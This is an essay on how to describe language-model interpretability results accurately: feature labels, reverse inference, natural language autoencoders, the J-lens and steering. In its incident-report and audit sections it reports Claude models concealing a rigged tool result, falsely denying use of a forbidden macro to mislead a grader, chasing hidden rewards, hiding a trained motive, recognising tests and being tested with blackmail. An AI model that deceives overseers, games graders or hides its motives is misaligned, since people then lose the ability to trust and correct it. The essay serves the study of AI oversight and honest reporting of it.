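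Words with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", lie close together in a model's space. Two models can use different spaces, even with different numbers of dimensions, and still capture the same meaning for "bridge" if the word has the same neighbours in both. According to Grindrod, a word's meaning therefore depends on its relations to other words, not on its position in one space. This view is a form of holism, because the meaning of each word depends on the whole network of relations between words.

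Features seem to offer a rival account. If an activation is a sum of features, perhaps the meaning of "king" is also a sum of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and so on. When the model reads "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", it might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly". Features would be the basic concepts from which the model builds all its meanings.

Grindrod replies that a sum can rebuild an activation without its parts having any meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips will be identical, and the same strip can help to rebuild many different words. Those words share ink and layout, not meaning. People can interpret many features, which is better evidence for the rival account. Grindrod accepts it as evidence, so the argument depends on what the features are like.

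Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". In a small one-layer model, four features contribute noticeably: one for "grow" and its forms, one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs to do with the human body. Together they describe how the word is used in the sentence, but nearly all of its meaning comes from the first, which is more or less the word itself. Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean. A random sample from a larger model includes features for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning, which are too specific to be the elements of other meanings. Grindrod concludes that features aren't more basic than words and belong beside them in the same network of relations.

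Grindrod sets out an answer for defenders of the rival account. Philosophers' attempts to define words by breaking their meanings into parts may have failed because they treated each part as either present or absent, whereas features vary in strength. But then it is hard to say what a king with half the usual amount of "royal" would be.

Holism also has trouble with the number of possible features, which is infinite because there is always another direction between any two. Infinitely many features are hard to treat as a network of separate items. Grindrod responds that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible, but it relies on intuition about meaning rather than on measurements of a model.

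Holism is compatible with using the word "concept" in Freiesleben's sense, since neither of the two conditions requires a feature to have its meaning independently of everything else. But it is a reason to avoid phrases such as "the building blocks of Claude's thoughts" and "the place where Claude keeps its idea of the bridge". "A feature that represents the bridge" avoids both problems and is no longer.

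### Replacing the label with a serial number

Computer scientists worried about such names long before language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". These names are wishful mnemonics, reminders of what the programmer hopes the code does. McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He says the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it does part of the job of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces this passage as quoted by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

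In McDermott's programs, the programmer chose the name "UNDERSTAND" in advance, whereas people label a feature after looking at texts that activate it. Some evidence therefore supports the label, and the test shows how much.

Suppose researchers know only that a feature is active on texts in which people apologise or confess, and that the model apologised more often when they strengthened the feature. A writer might describe this as "The model has a concept of guilt, which makes it apologise when it has done something wrong." Replacing "a concept of guilt" with a serial number gives "The model has F2718, which makes it apologise when it has done something wrong." The writer can then check each claim in the sentence against the evidence.

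| Claim | Does it still follow? | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| F2718 is active on apologies and confessions | Yes | |
| Strengthening F2718 leads to more apologies | Yes, at the strengths tested | |
| F2718 is about guilt, not just apologies | No | Activity on a thief's silent remorse, but not on "sorry for your loss" |
| F2718 makes the model apologise for its own mistakes | No | Activity after the model's own errors, and fewer apologies for them when researchers weaken F2718 |
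| The model feels guilty | No | No test of this kind would be enough |

The last three claims came from the word "guilt" and the end of the sentence. A version that keeps only the first two might read, "Researchers found a pattern that is active on apologies and confessions. When they strengthened it, the model apologised more often." This has 20 words, and the original has 17. If the further tests succeed, the writer can put "guilt" back, because McDermott objects only to unjustified names.

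A serial number such as F2718 is useful for checking a draft, but it would put readers off in the finished article. The test detects only what the label adds, so the writer should check verbs such as "decides" or "wants" in the same way.

Wording that sounds literal can also overclaim. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) objects to reports that Claude "decided" to blackmail an engineer in a test. The test left it a choice between blackmail and accepting shutdown, and 84% of the resulting texts described blackmail. In Salvaggio's account, the model followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt. That objection is reasonable, but Salvaggio also writes that whatever appears most often in the training data "happens most often in the model's text", which is too strong. Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge because researchers had changed its activations, while its training data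 stayed the same.

### How readers respond

The following experiments tested wording closely related to descriptions of features, but not those descriptions themselves. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant brain science makes an explanation more convincing. It used 18 psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanations gave a reason, such as people's trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included irrelevant brain science, such as a remark that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

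Eighty-one novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated the explanations from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave to bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, found more mixed results. Over 15 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 to 0.07).

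In their online study, 430 people with different levels of expertise rated up to four explanations each. Here the neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Judging roughly from the statistical model's coefficients, the irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 for a participant of average expertise, while a good explanation multiplied them by about 2. For someone without a high-school diploma, the neuroscience multiplied the odds by about 2.7, more than the effect of a good explanation. For neuroscientists at postdoctoral level or above, it lowered the odds by about 40%. The last two figures are uncertain because they depend on a steady change from one level of expertise to the next, and these groups had only 37 and 51 members.

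Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople, so the effect is probably real. It doesn't depend on technical vocabulary. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a study by Weisberg's group in which any reference to the brain was enough. An early study suggested that pictures of brains make research seem more credible, but the review *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little support for this, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several other failures to replicate it. The main argument against describing features as a "brain scan" is therefore that the term is inaccurate, though the experiments on text add some support.

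*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing explained. "Claude apologised because its apology feature was active" may be one of these explanations. If researchers know only that the feature is active on apologies, the sentence does little more than restate that Claude apologised, like the bad explanations in Weisberg's experiment. It becomes informative only if they have shown that changing the feature changes the apologies, which is Freiesleben's second condition.

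Experiments on humanlike descriptions of AI have mostly found little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of two fictitious AI systems, in either humanlike or literal language. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems when the descriptions were humanlike, and the type of product appeared to matter more. Two of the researchers, Bender and Inie, advocate literal wording.

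In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more extensive test with 815 people in the United States. The participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered similar questions. The main groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or a literal version. The humanlike version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the literal version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

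The researchers compared changes in opinion on 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the effect of AI on society. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 measures and were inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where the data favoured no difference on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the one about teachers.

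The method could detect changes of opinion. A further group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI and then viewed its effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result supports Hou and colleagues' conclusion that content may matter more than style, though they caution that small effects could build up over repeated exposure.

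Humanlike design may influence people more than humanlike wording does. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. An interpretability demonstration that lets the public talk to the model, as Golden Gate Claude did, may resemble that experiment more than an article does.

These results weaken the claim that a single article with the word "thinks" in it will change people's views of AI. They don't show that such wording is accurate, or that readers understand it correctly. Hou and colleagues asked participants for broad opinions, but didn't ask them to explain what was happening inside the model. Someone can read that Claude "was thinking about the bridge" and misunderstand what researchers measured without changing their opinion of AI safety.

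### Two explanations for general readers

Lee published his explainer in May 2024, a week after Anthropic announced its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. Alexander published his guide in September 2026, after researchers had two more years to find problems. This makes the comparison a little unfair to Lee, but the two writers also chose different wording.

Lee's introduction is the more literal. He describes features as vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent abstract concepts. He also tells readers what the researchers did to make Golden Gate Claude, which was to add the bridge vector to the model's internal representation of every word. A few phrases go beyond literal description, such as his statement that each layer contains the model's "updated understanding" of a word. He also writes that boosting a feature changes Claude's behaviour "in the way you might expect", but gives no example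 of a feature that behaved unexpectedly.

Alexander uses humanlike language much more freely. He writes that researchers hoped to find a neuron that fired whenever the AI was "thinking about cats", and that they build a detector by making the AI "think of cats" in various contexts. He explains combinations of neurons with an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". The example takes one sentence and needs no mathematics, but it leaves out activation strengths, so readers may imagine that features are simply on or off. He flags the metaphor in one place, where he writes that an AI will "try" to evade a detector during training and explains that the process is more like connections between neurons rearranging themselves.

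But Alexander also describes how the features disappointed researchers. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results, and features that had seemed precise, such as the one for "God", turned out to be much vaguer. Readers of his guide will be more cautious about the next label they see, even though he writes about AI as if it had thoughts.

The serial-number test shows where Lee's introduction needed the same caution. He writes that Anthropic found features associated with deception and other undesirable behaviours, and that the research could lead to new tools for detecting misbehaviour. If "deception" is replaced with F3141, the first claim still holds as a statement about the texts on which F3141 is active, but the second doesn't follow, because nothing in the sentence indicates that F3141 is active when the model itself deceives someone. Lee hedges fairly with "could",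 but he doesn't tell readers which evidence is missing.

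## Reporting that a feature was active

When researchers report that a feature labelled "deception" was active, many readers will conclude that the model was thinking about deceiving someone. That conclusion is an inference from the measured activity. Brain researchers have argued for years about when such inferences are justified, and much of that argument applies to language models.

### Reverse inference

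In a typical brain-imaging experiment, researchers choose a mental process, give people a task that involves it, and record which brain regions become active. In reverse inference, researchers see activity in a region and conclude that the process is taking place. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) described this practice as common and pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow logically, because a region that is active during pain may also be active during other things. The inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of imaging results, to estimate how much. The strength of the evidence depends largely on the region's selectivity, meaning how rarely it is active when the process is absent.

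In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article that used brain scans to argue that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter that activity in the region cited, the insular cortex, could reflect any of several psychological processes. In studies of decision making, it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones, so the same scans could have supported a more negative conclusion.

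Anyone who says "the feature was active, so the model was deceiving someone" is using the feature's activity to infer a process that nobody has observed. Feature labels don't avoid this problem, even though they are based on texts that activate the feature.

### How often an active feature means deception

Suppose a hypothetical "deception" feature is active on 90% of deceptive passages and 2% of all others, and one passage in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 are deceptive, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 1,998 of the other 99,900. So only 90 of the 2,088 passages on which the feature is active, or 4.3%, are deceptive.

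Bayes' rule gives the same result, with $D$ for a deceptive passage and $A$ for an active feature:

$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(A \mid D)\,P(D) + P(A \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 0.043$$

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of passages that are deceptive in the first place.

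| Deceptive passages | Chance that an active feature means deception |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

The feature provides the same amount of evidence in every row. It is 45 times as likely to be active on a deceptive passage as on any other, so its activity always multiplies the odds of deception by 45. If the odds start at 1 to 999, the probability of deception rises to only 4.3%. If the feature were active on every deceptive passage, the probability would be 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

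The right base rate depends on where the passage comes from. A company that monitors all its customers' chats is probably near the top of the table. Investigators who already have good reason to suspect a model of lying may be near the bottom, where an active feature looks like strong evidence. But the 2% may not apply to their texts, which are likely to mention lies, secrets and accusations. These could activate the feature even if the model was honest. If the feature were active on 30% of honest texts of this kind, its activation would raise an even chance of deception to 75%, not 98%.

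False alarms also become more likely as a text gets longer. If each unrelated token has a 0.1% chance of activating the feature, independently of the others, then checking 50 of them gives about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Poldrack had to estimate selectivity from existing imaging results. Researchers who study a language model can measure it by running the model on millions of texts and counting when a feature is active. They can also give the model the same text with one word changed, or alter an activation and see whether the answer changes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced one concept inside Claude with another. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that such an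 experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists". An untested reverse inference is therefore harder to excuse for a model than for a brain.

Brain activity is easier to interpret in another respect, because a person in a scanner can say that something hurts, and researchers usually have good reason to believe them. Nobody has an equally trusted way to establish that a model is deceiving someone or suspects it is being tested, so it is harder to find out how often a feature correctly indicates such things. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 have this difficulty, and the public heard both described as ways of reading Claude's thoughts.

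### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the label with whole sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA reconstructs activations, but it does so from text instead of a list of feature strengths.

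Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor comes close to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect match. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

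A good score doesn't guarantee a true description. If someone tells a friend to meet at "the café by the station where Napoleon once had breakfast", the friend will find the café even if Napoleon never went there.

NLAs produce similar errors. One NLA claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time to see how much each affected reconstruction. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims on the right subject helped more than unrelated false claims, so training may reward invented details for being on the right subject. Reconstruction improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

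The descriptions don't have to be readable. The score depends on whether the reconstructor succeeds, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and afterwards they found little evidence of a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

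Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations. It was instructed to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An NLA's description may sound like a thought partly because the NLA learned from examples written to sound that way.

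The researchers therefore read NLA descriptions for their themes and trust claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Their tests support both practices, but only for claims about the text Claude was reading, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether the same practices work for claims about Claude's reasoning.

#### Results from audits

NLAs have been most convincing when researchers treated a description as a lead to follow up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.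 They then found such examples in the training data, which is good evidence for that explanation even if you doubt every NLA description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study, which claimed that the systems that score a model's answers during training share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent with no access to the model's training data worked out the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

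That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the agent still failed more than five times in six. The result is weaker evidence about what the model was thinking at a given moment. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. When a description mentions the study, the information could come from the activation or from the verbalizer. An auditor can use the information either way, but it supports a sentence about what the model had in mind only if it came from the activation.

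#### What the 26% measures

Anthropic's summary states that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The researchers produced such figures by taking 50 random tokens from each response and generating a description for each token. They counted the whole response as aware if even one description referred to a test. One description that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". It suggests that Claude recognised a familiar kind of exercise, which it could do without suspecting that someone was checking its behaviour.

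Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule of one token in 50 arbitrary. They warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and recommend using the scores only for comparisons. The comparisons are fairly reliable. Less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations counted as showing test awareness. Across eleven tests, more realistic prompts never raised the score and often lowered it, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A writer can therefore say that NLAs found more signs of test recognition on SWE-bench than in ordinary use, but not that Claude knew it was being tested a quarter of the time.

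### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that produces lists of single words. It finds one direction in activation space for every token in Claude's vocabulary. Each direction is a feature, but its label is the token it makes the model more likely to write, not a description of the texts that activate it.

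To find the directions for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation there would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a grid of numbers, $J$, that converts an activation $h$ into its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own last step, $W$, turns that effect into a score for every token:

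$$\text{scores} = W \cdot \text{norm}(J h)$$

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model usually applies before this step. The researchers then read the tokens with the highest scores. If "spider" is at the top, this kind of activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model output "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out words the model is generally ready to output.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it resembles a global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind is a shared channel that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once.

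#### From spider to ant

In one experiment, Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was in the J-lens lists for the middle layers. The researchers measured the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and changed nothing else. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

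This is much better evidence than a reverse inference. If the researchers had only read "spider" in the list, the concept might have been a by-product with no influence on the answer. The swap shows that later layers used it. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the "spider" direction might simply contain some of the answer "8". They found that swaps like spider-to-ant took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than direct swaps of the answers, before the model had computed an answer.

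But the swap often fails. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, it produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Other swaps replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in several kinds of question. These succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the original word was only weakly present.

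#### Words that appear without being used

Another experiment is relevant to the sentence "the model was thinking X". Claude read passages in Spanish and then did one of four tasks, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists for all four. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Claude didn't depend on the word "Spanish" for these last two tasks, even though it appeared in the lists.

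To break lines at the right width, a model must keep track of how many characters it has written. Claude did this correctly, although numbers appeared in the J-lens lists only when the researchers asked about the count. So a model may be using information even when the matching word is missing from the lists.

Gurnee and colleagues describe other limits. The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection". The lists don't show how the words relate to one another. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. Harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough might bypass the J-space.

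Because a list of words leaves out how they relate, the word "fake" on it doesn't tell the reader who is being deceptive. The word appeared when Claude read false search results that someone had planted, when it read a scenario staged to tempt it into blackmail, and when it inserted an invented bug into a program. The deception was Claude's own only in the last case.

It also appeared, along with "secretly" and "fraud", when a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks received ordinary coding requests. An otherwise similar model without the training showed almost none of these words, so they probably weren't false alarms. But the words were already common after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat. The words alone therefore don't distinguish a model that intends to cheat from one that has only been trained on a lot of text about cheating.

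### Paper, company and headline

Each method reached the public through a research paper, a summary from Anthropic and coverage by others. Anthropic's summary of the J-space is *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and the coverage includes The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. The headline about NLAs in the table is *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Noqta, a small outlet.

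| | Paper | Anthropic's summary | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | An NLA "generates a text description" of an activation | "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | "Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English" |
| J-lens | Words an activation is "disposed to make the model say" | The word "is on its mind" | "Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable" |

In both rows, the wording changes most between the paper and the company's summary, where "activation" becomes "thoughts" or "mind". The headlines add comparatively little. "Translates" suggests a text that already existed and only needed converting, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the word themselves. "Monologue" is a poor name for a ranked list of words, though Ojha puts "inner monologue" in quotation marks in *Mind the J-Space*.

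The papers don't always use literal language either. The NLA paper's abstract refers to cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was in an evaluation, but the paper later explains that nobody can observe such a belief. A journalist who read only the abstract could in good faith report the belief as a finding.

Anthropic's summaries state important limits. The NLA summary warns that descriptions can be wrong and that invented claims about reasoning are harder to catch than invented claims about the text. The J-space summary says that the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, but it describes the spider-to-ant and France-to-China swaps without saying how often such swaps fail. A caption in The Decoder goes further, saying that the J-space "causally controls" Claude's thinking. The results support a more modest sentence: "Changing a word in the J-space often changed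 the answer to questions that needed an intermediate step, but it didn't affect routine tasks such as continuing a text."

### Incident reports

A sentence about what a model was thinking matters most in a report on something that went wrong, because readers will use it to judge whether the model made a mistake or meant to deceive. The writer should first say what "thinking" refers to. "The model thought it was in a test" may paraphrase the model's written reasoning, or it may summarise an NLA description or a J-lens list, neither of which the model wrote.

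Anthropic's researchers used both methods in an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, a user asked the model to use a code tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

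They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much features contribute to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a very similar case, possibly the same one. The J-lens list contained "hiding" when the model called the tool, before there was any result to hide, and "secret" after the wrong result arrived. The researchers trace "hiding" to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. A reporter who saw only these two words might mistakenly write that Claude was thinking about hiding the result. The evidence supports writing instead, "Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and it gave that answer without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one."

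Before writing that a model was thinking X when it did Y, an investigator needs four kinds of support:

1. Signs of X appear before Y, preferably at several neighbouring tokens.
2. Signs of X are rare in comparable cases where the model had the same instructions and a similar task but behaved properly.
3. Something other than the original reading points to X, such as the training data or the effect of rewording the prompt. A second reading of the same activations is weaker support, because both may reflect the same phrase in the instructions.
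4. When researchers remove X and run the case many times, Y becomes more or less frequent.

The blackmail scenario shows how much the last of these adds. Without interference, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it often wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This supports the claim that recognising the test helped to prevent blackmail in this scenario, but not that Claude behaved well only because it recognised the test, since it still refrained in the other 167 runs.

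One claim in Anthropic's summary of the NLA work has less evidence to support it. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code), but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. According to the summary, NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". The paper says only that the NLA descriptions "suggest" reasoning about a grader and a trick to mislead it. The behaviour fits that reading, because the false line would have little purpose if nobody was going to check.

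The follow-up experiment used Opus 4.6 and a different task. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random direction had a smaller effect.

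This makes it more credible that NLAs can detect unstated reasoning about rewards. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the interface that outside developers use. An experiment on Opus 4.6 also doesn't establish what happened when Mythos Preview wrote its script. An accurate report of that incident would be: "Claude used a macro and added a line denying it. Descriptions generated from its activations referred to misleading a grader."

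## Reporting a steering demonstration

The strongest evidence in Anthropic's audits came from steering, which means changing an activation, and seeing what happened to the output. Steering is also the easiest interpretability result to show to the public, because people can watch a model behave strangely without knowing what an activation is. However, the demonstration doesn't show them how much this behaviour reveals about the unsteered model.

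### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Researchers had turned up the model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, without retraining the model or adding an instruction to its prompt. In Anthropic's examples, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

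Anthropic said finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand" how language models work. The company called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It said the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime or deception.

The remark about understanding is cautious. The word "surgical" is less cautious, because it suggests few side effects, and the announcement doesn't report any measurement of them. The edit was precise in that it altered a single direction inside the model, but it changed what the model wrote about money, love and most other subjects.

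### What a demonstration can support

A steering demonstration could support several claims, and each needs its own test. The table lists the claims from most modest to most ambitious.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Changing this direction changes the output. | Steer the model on many prompts that nobody picked for their results, and compare it with the unsteered model. |
| Equally large pushes in other directions don't do the same. | Repeat the experiment with random directions and other features, at the same size. |
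| The change matches the label and spares other behaviour. | Measure the labelled behaviour, unrelated behaviour and general ability. |
| The unaltered model uses this direction for that job. | Weaken the direction where it is naturally active, try changes of a natural size, and check that later steps use the new value. |
| Researchers understand the computation. | Trace the route from input to output, rule out other routes, and predict new cases. |

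Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade evidence in a similar way in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They count a few selected successes as weak evidence even that a feature can control a task. They also count a change in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence about the feature's role in the model.

Golden Gate Claude was better than selected examples in one respect, because people could try any prompt. The demonstration supports this sentence: "When researchers turned up a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in most of its replies." The output also matched the feature's label. The demonstration didn't test whether another direction would have had the same effect, or whether Claude normally relies on this one when it writes about the bridge.

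### How often steering works

Readers can't tell from one striking conversation how often steering fails. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues counted failures on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They used steering vectors, which are directions computed from examples rather than taken from an autoencoder. For each behaviour, they separately averaged Llama 2 7B's activations on answers that showed it and on answers that didn't, then subtracted one average from the other.

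Adding these vectors made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for one set of questions to 50% for another. Steering worked best when the individual examples of a behaviour pointed in similar directions, so that their average represented them well. A statement such as "steering made the model more agreeable" can therefore be true on average even if steering had the opposite effect on a third of the questions. These figures come from one older model and may not apply to features from an autoencoder, but a reader can ask how often steering had the opposite effect in any demonstration.

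The result also depends on how strongly researchers steer the model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at a range of strengths. As the strength increased, the behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant to the question.

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow, and it can differ between prompts. In an attempt to rebuild Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B and an Eiffel Tower feature, a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure but had no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. At a strength of 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the self-description turned into repetitive gibberish.

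A report should give the steering strength and explain how the researchers chose it. If they tried many strengths on the same prompts and published the best result, the demonstration will look more reliable than it is. They can avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

### Pushes of the same size

A large push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, and sometimes the change will look meaningful. Researchers can test whether a particular direction matters by pushing equally hard in other directions and comparing the results.

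Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering on two small tasks. They gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. They computed a translation direction from the model's activity on such prompts. Then they scrambled the examples, so that "dog" might appear beside "gato", and added the direction to see whether it would restore the correct answer. They did the same in Qwen, another open model, with verbs in the present and past tense.

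They scored each push against a reference, in which they copied the activations from an unscrambled prompt into the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means the push favoured the right answer as much as the reference did, and 0 means it made no difference. In Llama, the translation direction scored 0.82. Pushes of the same size in four other directions, including a random one, scored between −0.32 and 0.09. This is good evidence that the direction itself mattered.

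In Qwen, the past-tense direction scored 0.54, while three comparison directions, including one from a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Only the random direction was clearly weaker, at 0.18. "Adding the past-tense direction made Qwen use the past tense" would be a true report, but readers would wrongly assume that this direction had a special connection with the past tense. Comparing it only with a random direction would not have revealed the problem.

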